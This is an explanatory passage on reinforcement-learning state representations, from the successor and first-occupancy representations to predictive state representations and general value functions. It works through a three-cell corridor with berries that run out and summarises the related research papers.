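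Nasir and colleagues could read the current subgoal from STRAT's internal activity, but not from that of the agent trained on reward alone. This supports the idea that reward alone had trained the memory poorly. However, the agent without STRAT also succeeded less often, so it had less experience of the later subgoals.

STRAT still depends on the designer's knowledge, because the correct descriptions come from the simulator, which has access to the agent's exact position and the hidden rules. On two of the medium tasks, predicting only the goal and subgoal helped little, while predicting only the agent's position and the effect of its last action worked about as well as predicting the full description, or better. The descriptions therefore didn't need to include the hidden rules on these tasks, but leaving out the position made the agent much worse. Outside a simulator, the agent's exact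 position may not be available as a training target, but its next observation always is, one step later.

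## Predicting future visits

An agent can also learn to predict its own movements, since it soon sees where it went. If it knows how often and how soon a policy will take it to each cell, it can work out the policy's value for any set of rewards on those cells. The oldest such representation counts every visit, so it leads to the same mistake about the berry as a Bellman equation on labels. Two newer ones adjust the count for rewards that run out. All three describe only the future, so the agent still needs a separate record of what it has eaten.

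### Counting every visit

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, or SR. It is a table with one entry for each pair of states, computed for a fixed policy:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ 1(sₜ₊ₖ = s′) ], with sₜ = s and k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here 1(…) is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. M(s, s′) is therefore the expected number of visits to s′ for an agent that starts in s, with each visit discounted by γ per step of delay. Starting in s′ counts as a visit.

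The table obeys a recursion:

M(s, s′) = 1(s = s′) + γ Σ P(s″|s) M(s″, s′), summing over the possible next states s″

This is the Bellman equation for a task with a reward of 1 in s′ and 0 everywhere else. Each column of the table is thus an ordinary value function, and the agent can learn it by TD learning without needing any rewards. After a step from s to s″, it moves each entry M(s, s′) a little towards 1(s = s′) + γM(s″, s′).

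To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each cell by the reward there and adds up the results:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′), summing over all states s′

In matrix form this is v = Mr, where M is the matrix (I − γT)⁻¹ that solved the linear system for v. The SR separates M, which depends on the environment and the policy, from the rewards r, while an ordinary value function combines them. When only the rewards change, the agent can keep M and compute all the new values with one multiplication.

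In the three-cell example, an agent in C that always goes left has M(C, L) = 4.737, M(C, C) = 5.263 and M(C, R) = 0. These add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), because the agent is always in some cell. If every visit to L gave a reward of 3 and every visit to C gave −1, the value of C would be 3 × 4.737 − 5.263, or about 8.95. The agent could calculate this without learning anything new about the corridor.

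Dayan wanted better generalisation, and argued that states should count as similar when similar states follow them. L and R both lead straight to C, so their rows in the table differ only in the agent's current visit, whereas their one-hot labels have nothing in common.

For the berry, the SR gives "always left" a value of 4.737 × 1 = 4.737 instead of 0.9. The count of visits is correct, but the SR multiplies it by 1, as if every visit to L earned a berry.

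### Reusing old policies on new rewards

A table with an entry for each pair of states soon becomes too large. Successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace it with a shorter list of predictions. The designer or a network describes each state and action by a few numbers φ(s, a), and the agent predicts their discounted sum:

ψ(s, a) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ φ(sₜ₊ₖ, aₜ₊ₖ) ], with sₜ = s and aₜ = a

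If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), then the action value is the same weighted sum of the successor features, Q(s, a) = w·ψ(s, a). For a new task of this kind, the agent only has to find new weights w. With one-hot features, the successor features are the successor representation (SR).

So far the agent can only evaluate a policy it already has. *Generalised policy improvement* lets it combine several. Suppose that it has stored a table Mᵖ(s, a, s′) for each policy p that it knows, where a is the first action. Given a new reward vector, which lists the reward in each cell, it computes the action values of all these policies. It then takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

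best action in s = the a that maximises maxₚ Σ Mᵖ(s, a, s′) r(s′)

The agent repeats the comparison at every step, so it can follow one old policy for a while and then another. When the tables are exact and the rewards are permanent, the resulting policy performs at least as well as each of the old policies.

Suppose the agent knows the policies "always left" and "always right", and L now gives a reward of 1 on every visit and R gives 3. From C, always going left is worth 4.737 and always going right is worth 14.211, so the agent goes right without any practice on the new rewards.

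### Counting only the first visit

Moskovitz and colleagues proposed the first-occupancy representation, or FR, in 2021 for rewards that an agent can collect only once. It leaves out all visits after the first:

F(s, s′) = E[γᴷ], where K is the number of steps until the agent first reaches s′

If the agent never reaches s′, the entry is 0. The recursion has two cases:

F(s, s′) = 1 if s = s′

F(s, s′) = γ Σ P(s″|s) F(s″, s′) otherwise

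The FR differs from the SR only in that it stops at 1 once the agent is in s′, while the SR adds 1 and keeps counting.

For "always left", F(C, L) = 0.9 × F(L, L) = 0.9 and F(C, R) = 0. With a berry worth 1 at each end, C is worth 0.9, which is correct. For the coin flip, F(C, L) = 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × F(C, L)), so F(C, L) = 0.45/0.595 ≈ 0.756. F(C, R) is the same, and the two add up to the 1.513 found earlier.

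For an agent that starts in L, the FR also gives the right value, 1 + 0 under "always left" and 1 + 0.81 under "always right". It distinguishes the two cases because it stores how much of C's 0.9 comes from each berry.

Moskovitz and colleagues proved that repeated use of the recursion converges to the correct table. If the agent starts with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, every entry is within γᵏ of its true value after k rounds. For γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the error below 0.01.

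They compared the two ways of counting on a version of MountainCar, a standard problem in which a car has to swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The reward could be anywhere on the right-hand hill. The agent had nine ready-made policies, each of which pushed the car in the direction it was already moving, with a fixed power between 0.1 and 0.9. The best policy depends on where the reward is, because with too little power the car never gets high enough, and with too much it wastes time climbing the left-hand hill.

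The agent learned successor features and first-occupancy features for every policy in an empty valley, over 100 episodes of 200 steps. The first-occupancy version counted a feature only when it first rose above 0.7, while the successor features also counted each time the car rolled back past the same point. The researchers then used each representation to choose the best power for an example reward location. The choice based on first-occupancy features was closer to the best power with 4 to 20 features, but not with 2.

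Reaching the reward in this test ends the episode rather than using anything up. Later visits to the same place therefore never happen, but the agent learned its features in a valley where it could return. The SR would have been right if the agent had known in advance where its episodes would end. The FR doesn't require this knowledge, so it is useful for reaching goals as well as for eating berries. A simulated robot arm that had practised for a million steps without task rewards also learned a reaching task faster with first-occupancy features than with successor features.

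### Chaining first visits into a plan

Each entry in the FR is an expected discount, so the entries for successive parts of a plan can be multiplied. An agent in C that follows "always left" until it reaches L, and then "always right" until it reaches R, gets the first berry at a discount of 0.9 and the second at 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The plan's total value is 1.629, the highest possible. Entries in the SR are counts, and multiplying them gives nothing useful.

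Moskovitz and colleagues built a planning method on this. For every state s, the agent keeps Γ(s), the best discount it has found so far for reaching the goal, and improves it by looking for a good place to change policies:

Γ(s) ← the largest F(s, s′) Γ(s′) over all known policies and all subgoals s′

If the environment is deterministic and some sequence of the known policies leads to the goal, the method finds the shortest path those policies allow.

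In their test, the agent moved around Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid divided by walls. It had only four policies, each of which always moved in one direction, and a new goal appeared each time it reached the current one. Generalised policy improvement did poorly because it evaluates each policy as if the agent will follow it from then on, and the agent could not reach most goals in a straight line. Three rounds of planning were enough to match a standard planner that had full information about the environment, since no path needed more than three turns. The agent also matched that planner when the researchers made some moves random.

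With several goals, the agent also has to decide what order to visit them in. Moskovitz and colleagues compare this to the travelling salesman problem, and in general their method has to try every order. For ten berries there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, possible orders. The FR lets the agent evaluate each leg with little computation, but choosing among so many orders is still difficult.

### Rewards that shrink

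Between a berry that is gone after one visit and a reward that never runs out lie rewards that fade with use. One could count the first N visits in full and ignore the rest. The recursion for N visits then depends on the table for N − 1, which depends on the table for N − 2, so the agent has to learn and store N tables. Moskovitz and colleagues considered this in their 2023 paper on diminishing rewards and chose to weight each repeat visit by a further factor λ instead, which takes only one table:

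Φ(s, s′) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ λⁿ 1(sₜ₊ₖ = s′) ], where n is the number of visits to s′ before step t + k, counting from step t

The recursion again has two cases:

Φ(s, s′) = 1 + λγ Σ P(s″|s) Φ(s″, s′) if s = s′

Φ(s, s′) = γ Σ P(s″|s) Φ(s″, s′) otherwise

The extra λ appears only when the agent is in s′, because that is when the reward there shrinks, whereas the discount factor γ reduces every reward at every step. Setting λ to 0 gives the FR and setting it to 1 gives the SR.

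Suppose that the reward in L starts at 1 and λ is 0.8. Under "always left", the agent is back in L every two steps, so

Φ(L, L) = 1 + 0.8 × 0.81 × Φ(L, L), which gives Φ(L, L) = 1/0.352 ≈ 2.841

and Φ(C, L) = 0.9 × 2.841 ≈ 2.557. Adding up the rewards one by one gives the same result: 0.9 + 0.583 + 0.378 + …, in which each term is 0.648 times the one before.

| λ | Rewards on the first four visits to L | Value of C under "always left" |
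|---|---|---|
| 0 (FR) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.900 |
| 0.8 | 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 | 2.557 |
| 1 (SR) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.737 |

When applied repeatedly, the recursion converges for every λ, and each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Moskovitz and colleagues found that it converged faster for smaller λ in Four Rooms.

### Why the values alone are not enough

The λ representation obeys a recursion, yet the values that come from it do not obey one of their own. Multiplying each entry of the recursion by the matching reward and adding them up gives

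V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s″|s) V(s″) − γ(1 − λ) r(s) Σ P(s″|s) Φ(s″, s)

The first two terms are the Bellman equation. They overestimate the value, because V(s″) is calculated as if the agent had not just used the reward in s. The last term subtracts the excess, which depends on how often and how soon the agent will return to s. When λ is 1, this last term disappears.

For the agent that starts in L with both berries uneaten, the first two terms give 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 under either policy. Under "always left", subtracting the correction of 0.9 × F(C, L) = 0.81 gives a value of 1. Under "always right", the agent never returns to L, so the correction is zero and the value is 1.81.

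A Bellman equation that used only values and rewards would have to compute the correction from them. This is impossible because a value is a sum, and different predictions can have the same sum. For example, if both berries are worth 1, C has the same value whether the predictions are 0.9 for L and 0 for R, or 0 for L and 0.9 for R. More generally, adding any pattern w to every row of the table leaves all the values unchanged, as long as Σ w(s′) r(s′) = 0. But the correction changes wherever w is not zero, so no function of the values and rewards can return it.

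This argument has a small gap, because the proof alters the table freely without showing that the new table belongs to a policy an agent could follow in a real environment. The three cells help because "always left" and "always right" are both possible policies, and comparing them rules out any equation that computes V(s) only from r(s) and the values of the next states.

Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that an agent needs the λ representation to evaluate policies under diminishing rewards. This holds for an agent that computes values recursively from state labels alone. If the state also includes one bit per berry, the ordinary Bellman equation works. An agent that averages complete returns from the start of each episode doesn't need the λ representation either, because it doesn't use a recursion.

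### Tests on grids, images and foraging

The experiments in the 2023 paper mostly test whether an agent does better when the λ in its table matches the true value, which was 0.5 in the main navigation tests. In the simplest test, the researchers evaluated a fixed policy on a six-by-six grid with one rewarding cell. They compared tables for λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, which they computed from the recursion, learned by TD learning, or approximated with a neural network. The action values were most accurate with λ = 0.5 in all three cases. This follows from the definition, so the test mainly checks that the method can be learned.

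In Two Rooms, the agent had to learn its own policy. One reward started at 10 and two started at 5, and each halved with every visit. The researchers changed Q-learning so that the agent learned the λ representation and used it with the current rewards to compute action values. After 500 episodes, agents with λ = 0.5 did better than those with λ = 0 or λ = 1. Correct value targets also helped an actor-critic agent with an LSTM as memory. In this kind of agent, one network output chooses actions and another estimates values. Each of these results comes from only three training runs.

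The Four Rooms experiment tested generalised policy improvement. The agent already had four policies, each trained to reach a reward in a different room. It then had at most 40 steps to collect three new rewards, initially worth 5, 10 and 5. The policies were the same for every λ, so any difference in return came from how the agent evaluated them. Over 50 episodes, the agent earned the highest returns with λ = 0.5. The result was similar when 20% of moves went to a random neighbouring cell.

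The researchers then repeated the test with images. The agent saw the rooms from its own position in 128-by-128-pixel images and used the last seven frames. A network, rather than a table, learned the λ version of successor features. λ = 0.5 again worked best.

The last set of experiments concerned foraging, where an animal has to decide when to leave a patch of food. By the usual rule, the *marginal value theorem*, it should leave when the patch's yield falls to the average for the environment. If a patch gives 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the average is 3 per step, the animal should leave after the second helping. The theorem does not determine where the animal should go next. An agent with a λ representation can decide both when to leave and where to go, because it compares the value of staying with the value of going to each of the other patches.

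In these experiments the agent also learned λ. Whenever it stayed in the same place for two steps, it adjusted λ to reduce the squared difference between the new reward and λ times the old one. Rewards of 10 and then 5, for example, push λ towards 0.5. Agents that learned λ this way did better than agents that kept a wrong value, and on average left patches at about the times the marginal value theorem predicts.

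The best route can also change completely with λ. One environment had a single large reward on one side and many small rewards with a larger total on the other. With λ = 1, the agent went to the large reward and stayed there. With λ = 0.1, it moved along the small rewards and spent a few steps at each.

### When λ is wrong

In Four Rooms, agents with λ = 1 stayed too long at rewards that were running out, and agents with λ = 0 left too early. To see why, suppose two patches are side by side, moving between them takes no longer than staying, and each visit to a patch halves its reward. The best plan is then always to take the larger of the two next rewards. Suppose an agent has just received 8 from its patch, which will give 4 next time. With λ = 1, it expects another 8, so it stays even if the other patch offers 6. With λ = 0, it expects nothing more from its patch, so it leaves even if the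 other patch offers only 3.

Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that an overly large λ could explain why animals often stay too long in depleted patches. The hypothesis is reasonable, but their experiments used only simulated agents.

They also proved a bound on how much generalised policy improvement can lose. One part of the bound grows in proportion to the error in the agent's assumed λ. Another part stays above zero for diminishing rewards even if the agent has the right λ and exact tables, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the combined policy is at least as good as each of the old ones.

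A λ below 1 makes an agent's value estimates more pessimistic, which can be useful even if rewards don't diminish. Deep reinforcement learning tends to overestimate values, and a common remedy is to train two value networks and use the lower estimate. The researchers instead trained one network and let the agent choose λ from 0, 0.5 and 1 during training. This matched the two-network method on two simulated robots. The agent settled on low values of λ for a hopping robot, but on 1 for a running robot, where a low fixed λ had done badly. The researchers call these results very preliminary.

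### A table that looks only forward

Suppose the agent has eaten the left berry and is back in C. The FR still gives F(C, L) = 0.9, so "always left" still appears to be worth 0.9, although its true value is now 0. The table counts the first visit from now on and does not record whether an earlier visit has already used up the reward. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the λ representation evaluates the future as though the agent had never been to the rewarding places.

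One fix is to change the reward vector. At the start, the rewards in L, C and R are (1, 0, 1). After the agent takes the first berry, they are (0, 0, 1), and the same table gives "always left" a value of 0 and "always right" a value of 0.9. An agent that uses generalised policy improvement therefore goes right and earns the full 1.629. For a diminishing reward, each visit to a cell multiplies its entry in the vector by λ.

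The updated vector acts as a memory, and its two nonzero entries carry the same information as the two bits a designer could add to the state. But the vector leaves the agent with less to learn. On a five-by-five grid where any cell may hold a berry, the FR has 625 entries for each policy, and the vector adds 25 numbers. Adding a bit for every cell to the state would give about 839 million possible states.

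Something has to keep the reward vector up to date, though. In the tabular navigation tests, the researchers gave the agent the current rewards at every step, and they suggest that another module could do this in a larger system. An agent that can see which cell it is in and knows λ could also update the vector itself. If it isn't sure where it has been, it still has to learn a memory.

Even when the agent has the current rewards, some tables still lead it to choose badly. The SR is good enough for the berries, since after the agent eats the left one, it gives "always left" a value of 0 and "always right" a value of 4.737. Moskovitz and colleagues describe a case where the SR fails. An agent starts between a cell that gives 10 once and a cell that gives 6 at every step, and it can stay in either. With γ = 0.99, the SR values the first cell at about 1,000 and the second at about 600, so the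 agent goes to the first cell, collects the 10, and then has to walk back. It earns 10 over the first two steps. An agent with the correct λ for each cell goes straight to the second cell and earns 6 + 5.94 = 11.94 over those steps. After that, both earn the same. The loss is small here, but updating the rewards afterwards could not have prevented it.

Even with the correct table and current rewards, an agent may underestimate how much reward it will earn. At the start, "always left" and "always right" are each worth 0.9, although the agent will earn 1.629 by switching between them. If it knows only these two policies and can choose between entering the corridor and taking a single reward worth 1.2, it will take the 1.2. Planning with a chain of first visits would avoid this mistake, because the agent could then see that it can fetch both berries.

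The other fix is to give the agent a standard form of memory, such as a window of recent frames or a recurrent network like the LSTM in Two Rooms. If the memory records exactly which rewards remain, the ordinary SR over states that include this memory gives correct values, so the agent no longer needs a special way of counting.

Continuous spaces cause a separate difficulty. An agent there may never return to exactly the same point, so it has to count visits to regions, and for λ below 1 the entries for the parts of a region don't sum to the entry for the whole. Under the coin flip, the FR gives 0.756 each for L and R, or 1.513 together. But if L and R form one region with a single reward, the agent always reaches it on its first trip, so the entry is 0.9. Moskovitz and colleagues trained networks anyway, without a full theory for the continuous case. Their method also assumes that each state's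 λ stays the same across tasks, which makes sense if λ reflects the kind of food that grows there.

### Rewards that grow back

If rewards only shrink, an agent that runs long enough will use them all up. The λ representation therefore suits tasks where all rewards are restored at the start of each episode. Moskovitz and colleagues sketch three ways a reward could recover during an episode.

In the version that is simplest to describe, the reward depends on the number of visits divided by the time since the last one, so a cell recovers while the agent stays away. This version has no closed-form recursion. In another version, each visit removes a fixed fraction of the reward, and the loss then fades by a constant factor per step. This version has a recursion, but it needs a second table, an SR with a smaller discount factor. In the last version, a reward grows by a constant factor at every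 step the agent spends elsewhere. This version also has a recursion, but the value of a cell the agent ignores can grow without limit, so the agent would have to cap its estimates.

The researchers tested only the version that lacks a recursion, in a small experiment, and left a fuller study to later work. In all three versions, the current reward depends on the agent's earlier visits and on time. The relevant time is the time since the last visit in the first version, the time since each visit in the second, and the total elapsed time in the third. An agent that has to keep its own reward vector would therefore need a clock as well as a record of where it has been.

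### Newer representations

Recent work has extended the SR in directions other than consumption. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado, 2025) studies the *default representation*, which accounts for rewards in measuring how closely two states are connected. Both it and the SR can be written as sums over all paths from s to s′, weighted by each path's probability. The SR multiplies this probability by γ for each step, while the default representation multiplies it by exp(r(path)/β), where r(path) is the total reward along the path and β is a constant.

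The difference matters when some routes carry larger penalties than others. In the grids Tse and colleagues used, each step has a penalty of 1 and stepping on a red tile has a penalty of 20. Two cells on either side of a red tile are close together in the SR but far apart in the default representation. They found that the default representation was better than the SR at guiding agents around such tiles, and that agents using it also collected more reward while exploring. However, an agent can reuse it directly only when the changes are limited to rewards at the end of an episode, because the other rewards are built into it. It also adds a cell's reward again each time a path crosses the cell, so, like the SR, it models the reward as permanent.

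In *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) avoid learning successor features by choosing features that are only rescaled, in expectation, by each step of a fixed policy. If one step multiplies a feature's expected value by e, then k steps multiply it by eᵏ, and the discounted sum is the feature's present value divided by 1 − γe.

Under the coin flip, the three cells have features of this kind. One is 1 in every cell, with e = 1. Another is 1 in L and R and −1 in C, with e = −1, because each step reverses its sign. Adding half of each gives the reward vector (1, 0, 1). With γ = 0.9, the multipliers are 10 for the first feature and 1/1.9, or about 0.526, for the second, so C is worth 5 − 0.263 = 4.737, the familiar value for berries that never run out.

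Côté-Gauthier and colleagues tested the method on a grid with 84 open cells, where the goal switched between two places every 250,000 steps. Their agents kept earning close to the maximum through every switch, while two comparison agents, a standard deep Q-network and one that learned successor features, lost most of their return each time. The comparison is uneven because those two learned from images, while the new agents built their features from the names of the cells. Reaching the goal also ended the episode, so no agent had to continue from a place where it had already collected the reward.

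## Using predictions of future observations as the state

The first-occupancy representation predicts that an agent in C can reach L in one step, whether or not the left berry is still there. The agent looks this prediction up under the label C, which is the same on every visit. If it instead computes its predictions from its history, it can predict that going left will lead to an empty cell once it has eaten the left berry. At the start it would have predicted a berry there, so the prediction also records whether it has eaten that berry.

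In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) proposed using predictions of future observations as the agent's whole state, which they called a predictive state representation (PSR). A PSR is a form of memory, because the agent computes it from the past, but each number in it is the probability of something the agent could check by acting.

### Tests

A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "go left, see a berry". It succeeds if the agent takes those actions and sees those observations. The prediction p(t | h) is the probability that test t succeeds after history h, given that the agent takes the test's actions.

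In the three-cell example, suppose that the agent sees the name of each cell it enters and whether there is a berry in it. At either end, any action takes it back to C. Two tests then tell an agent in C where to go:

| Berries eaten so far | Go left, see a berry | Go right, see a berry |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Left only | 0 | 1 |
| Right only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

An agent that goes wherever it expects a berry earns the full 1.629. The last row is the same whatever order the agent ate the berries in, so the predictions don't include that order.

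After the agent takes action a and sees observation o, it updates each prediction by the ordinary rule for conditional probability:

p(t | h, a, o) = p(a, o, t | h) / p(a, o | h)

Here "a, o, t" is the longer test that begins with a and o and continues with t. At the start, the test "go left, see a berry, go back, see C" has probability 1. Adding "go left, see a berry" to the end makes the probability 0, because the berry does not grow back. Adding "go right, see a berry" instead keeps it at 1. Dividing both results by the original test's probability, 1, gives (0, 1), as in the table.

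The same rule works when the agent is uncertain where a berry is. Suppose there is only one berry, equally likely to be at either end, so both predictions start at ½. The agent goes left and finds nothing. The probability of finding nothing on the left was ½, and the probability of finding nothing on the left and then a berry on the right was also ½. The prediction for the right is now ½ divided by ½, or 1, although the agent has never been there. A list of eaten berries would not contain this information.

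### How many tests are enough

The longer tests in these fractions need probabilities too. A set of predictions is a PSR only if the agent can use it to compute the probability of every possible test. In a linear PSR, each probability is a weighted sum of the predictions for a few *core tests* q₁, …, qₖ:

p(t | h) = m₁ p(q₁ | h) + … + mₖ p(qₖ | h)

The weights depend on t but not on the history. To update its state, the agent computes the numerator and denominator of each fraction as weighted sums of its current predictions, then divides.

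Littman and colleagues proved that if a hidden-state model with n states describes the environment, a linear PSR needs at most n core tests. Each test has n success probabilities, one for each hidden state the agent might be in. The test's probability after any history is the average of these, weighted by how likely each hidden state is. At most n such lists of probabilities can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The agent can therefore compute the probability of every other test from those of at most n core tests.

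The proof includes a search that starts with one-step tests, lengthens them one step at a time, and keeps each test that is independent of those already kept. No core test needs more than n steps. But the search requires the hidden-state model, so an agent that starts without that model cannot use the search.

The berry example has eight reachable states, but a linear PSR needs only seven core tests because an agent that has eaten both berries has the same future whether it is in L or R. The two tests in the table are enough to identify the situation in C, but a linear PSR needs others too. For example, the probability of finding a berry on the left and then another on the right is 1 in the table's first row and 0 in the other three. These values are the product of the table's two columns, and no weighted sum of the columns gives them.

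A nonlinear PSR allows formulas such as this product. If ten cells with berries surround C, the agent needs only ten predictions when it is in C, whereas a linear PSR needs 1,024. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) describes a similar case in which the agent can rotate a row of k bits but sees only one of them. A linear PSR needs 2ᵏ core tests for this case, while a nonlinear one needs k + 1.

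PSRs can also be derived without assuming hidden states, from an infinite table of test probabilities with a row for every history and a column for every test. The number of core tests is the table's rank, the largest number of linearly independent columns. Some tables of rank 3 match no hidden-state model with finitely many states, so PSRs can describe more environments than such models can. This is because a PSR's weights can be negative, while a hidden-state model can only multiply and add probabilities.

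### Counting down to a reward

In the button task, the agent sees three blank steps after a tone and earns a reward if it presses on the third. If the reward counts as an observation, three tests are enough for the delay:

| Blank step | Press, get a reward | Wait, press, get a reward | Wait twice, press, get a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0 |

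When the agent waits and sees another blank, each prediction moves one column to the left. The predictions therefore count down to the reward, whereas the complete serial compound counts up from the cue. The first column alone would be enough for the agent to know when to press, but it is 0 on both of the first two steps, so, like the state "early", it cannot update itself correctly.

Littman and colleagues use a problem called float/reset in which the time since an event matters and has no upper limit. The agent moves along a row of five places that all look the same. The action "float" moves it one place left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the end of the row blocks the move. "Reset" takes it to the right-hand end. The agent sees a 1 if it resets when already there, and a 0 otherwise.

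The chance of seeing a 1 on a reset is 1 if the agent has not floated since the last reset, 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2 with more floats. An agent can't predict this exactly from a fixed-length window of recent history, because the last reset may have happened before the window starts. A linear PSR needs five core tests, but a nonlinear one needs only the probability of seeing a 1 if the agent resets now and the probability if it floats once and then resets. These are (0.5, 0.5) after one float and (0.5, 0.375) after two, so the agent can use the pair to tell how many times it has floated since the last reset.

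### Rewards the agent cannot see

The original theory covers only observations. Suppose the agent sees the names of the cells but not the berries or the reward. Every test then has the same probability before and after the agent eats, so the PSR assigns both situations the same state. The agent's history would distinguish them, because it shows whether the agent has been to L.

*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) includes an example of this problem in which an agent in a corridor of five cells earns a reward for picking up a load at one end and another for dropping it at the other. The agent can see whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load. There are ten hidden states but only five core tests, because each position looks the same with or without a load.

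A PSR can represent the rewards exactly with a weighted sum only if the list of rewards for the hidden states is a weighted sum of the core tests' lists. That isn't true here, and the closest approximation gives a reward of 0.5 for every action at either end, loaded or not. An agent that plans with these rewards goes to one end and stays there, like the agent that always goes left for a berry it has already eaten. Its average return in the real task was 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for random actions.

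Baisero and Amato found that 8 of 63 standard test problems had rewards that a PSR could not represent exactly. They therefore proposed predicting rewards as well as observations. Each new prediction is the probability of a test multiplied by the expected reward for one further action, and again the agent needs no more of them than there are hidden states. In the berry example, the expected reward for going left from C would be 1 at the start and 0 after the agent has eaten there, even if it never saw the berry. On the six of these eight problems that they could solve, planning with these predictions gave policies as good as those from the hidden-state model.

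A simpler remedy is to treat each reward as an observation, as in the button task. Baisero and Amato object that rewards are sometimes available only during training, in which case the agent cannot rely on them afterwards.

### Predictions about a policy

A test specifies every action in advance, so predicting far into the future requires a long test. A *general value function*, or GVF, instead predicts what will happen if the agent follows a certain policy. *General Value Function Networks* (Schlegel, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2018) defines a GVF question as a policy, a signal to add up (the *cumulant*) and a discount factor, which may depend on what the agent has seen. The answer is the expected discounted sum of the signal. An ordinary value function is a GVF whose signal is the reward, and each column of the SR is a GVF whose signal is a visit to one cell. *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized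 Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) describes an earlier system, Horde, that learned many GVFs alongside its main task.

In the berry example, the agent could predict the discounted number of berries it would find if it always went left. From C, this prediction is 0.9 at the start and 0 once the agent has eaten the left berry.

One GVF is enough for the button task because its value can distinguish all three blank steps. For example, the policy can be to keep waiting, with a signal of 1 when the trial ends and a discount factor of 0.9. If the signal one step ahead is not discounted, the GVF's value is 0.81 on the first blank step, 0.9 on the second and 1 on the third.

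Schlegel and colleagues built recurrent networks in which each number in the summary is trained to estimate a GVF. They wanted to make training less sensitive than in ordinary recurrent networks to how many steps back the algorithm traces each error. In a GVF network, the target for each number is the next value of the signal plus the discounted next value of the number. This target is available after one step, as in TD learning, whereas the target for predicting a sensor reading 100 steps ahead would not be available for 100 steps.

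On two sets of time-series data, the GVF networks were about as accurate as a standard recurrent network and depended less on how far back the algorithm traced errors. In many cases, one step back was enough. However, the researchers had to supply the questions, and their choice affected both how fast the networks learned and how accurate they became.

### Uncertain states and many policies

Successor features assume that the agent knows its state. Vértes and Sahani (2019), in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, extended them to an agent that has only a belief about a hidden state. The agent averages the successor features of the possible hidden states, weighted by how likely each one is:

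expected successor features = (I − γT)⁻¹ μ

Here μ contains the features' expected current values under the agent's belief, and T converts expected features at one step into expected features at the next. Suppose again that one berry is at an unknown end, and let the feature be finding a berry. Under "always left", the feature's discounted sum from C is 0.9 if the berry is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, so the average is 0.45. Once the agent has found L empty, the expected sum is 0.

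The agent has to learn both how the hidden state changes and how to infer it. Vértes and Sahani alternate between two phases. In the "sleep" phase, the agent's model generates imaginary sequences of hidden states and observations, and a network learns to infer the features of the hidden states from the observations. In the "wake" phase, the agent uses this network on real observations and adjusts T to predict how the inferred features will change. The agent can learn the successor features in either phase, but those learned from real observations reflect the data even when the model is inaccurate. Vértes and Sahani report that such features supported learning in noisy environments where an agent could not learn a successful policy directly.

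Their formula assumes that, under the policy, the next hidden state depends only on the current one. This is true of "always left", but it is true of an agent that searches the left end first and then the right only if the hidden state also includes where the agent has looked.

*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) avoids this restriction by describing each policy as a tree, with an action at the root and a branch for every observation that might follow. The agent's state is a PSR vector q. Each policy π has a matrix Aπ that maps q to the successor features Aπq, and the *successor feature set* contains the matrices of all policies. Given a new reward with weights w on the features, the agent looks for the policy with the largest w·Aπq.

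This combines the two kinds of prediction. The PSR shows which berries remain, and the successor features show how much of each feature the agent would collect under each policy. Because the set of policies includes going left and then right, the agent can value the corridor at 1.629 rather than the 0.9 it would get from "always left" or "always right".

The drawback is the large number of policies. With two actions, two observations and five steps, a tree has 31 points at which the agent chooses an action, so there are 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, deterministic policies. Brantley and colleagues' algorithm avoids evaluating each one separately by building longer policies out of shorter ones. But it requires an accurate model of the environment, and they state that it does not scale to large, unknown environments.

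### Summaries that predict themselves

A PSR has to predict every observation, including those that do not matter. The self-predictive summaries that Ni and colleagues studied only have to predict the reward and their own next value. In practice, one network f turns the history into a summary and another, g, predicts the next summary from the current one and the action. Training adds the following error, multiplied by a constant, to the usual error in the agent's values:

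‖g(f(h), a) − f(h′)‖²

where h′ is the history one step later. With correct action values, the reward prediction comes for free.

Training can reduce this error without teaching the agent anything. If every summary shrinks to half its size, and the predictions shrink with them, the error falls to a quarter. Eventually, all histories may have nearly the same summary, or the summary may vary in only a few directions. Researchers call this *collapse*. Ordinary TD learning does not have this problem because its target includes the reward, so a constant is not the right answer in general.

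The usual remedy is a *stop-gradient*, which treats the target f(h′) as a constant while the algorithm adjusts the weights, so that training moves the prediction towards the target and not the reverse. The target comes from a copy of f that either matches the current network or follows it slowly as a running average. Ni and colleagues proved that, for linear networks with g always optimal, stop-gradient training preserves the sizes of the summary's components and the angles between them, so components that start out distinct stay distinct. The proof does not cover nonlinear networks or the effect of the error in the agent's values, which trains the same network.

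In experiments, the stop-gradient also helped nonlinear networks. On four simulated robots, the agents' 50-number summaries initially varied in all 50 directions. Training without a stop-gradient left far fewer directions and the agents received less reward, while training with one preserved many more directions. On 20 small grid tasks, only the version with a running average kept summaries that varied in every direction.

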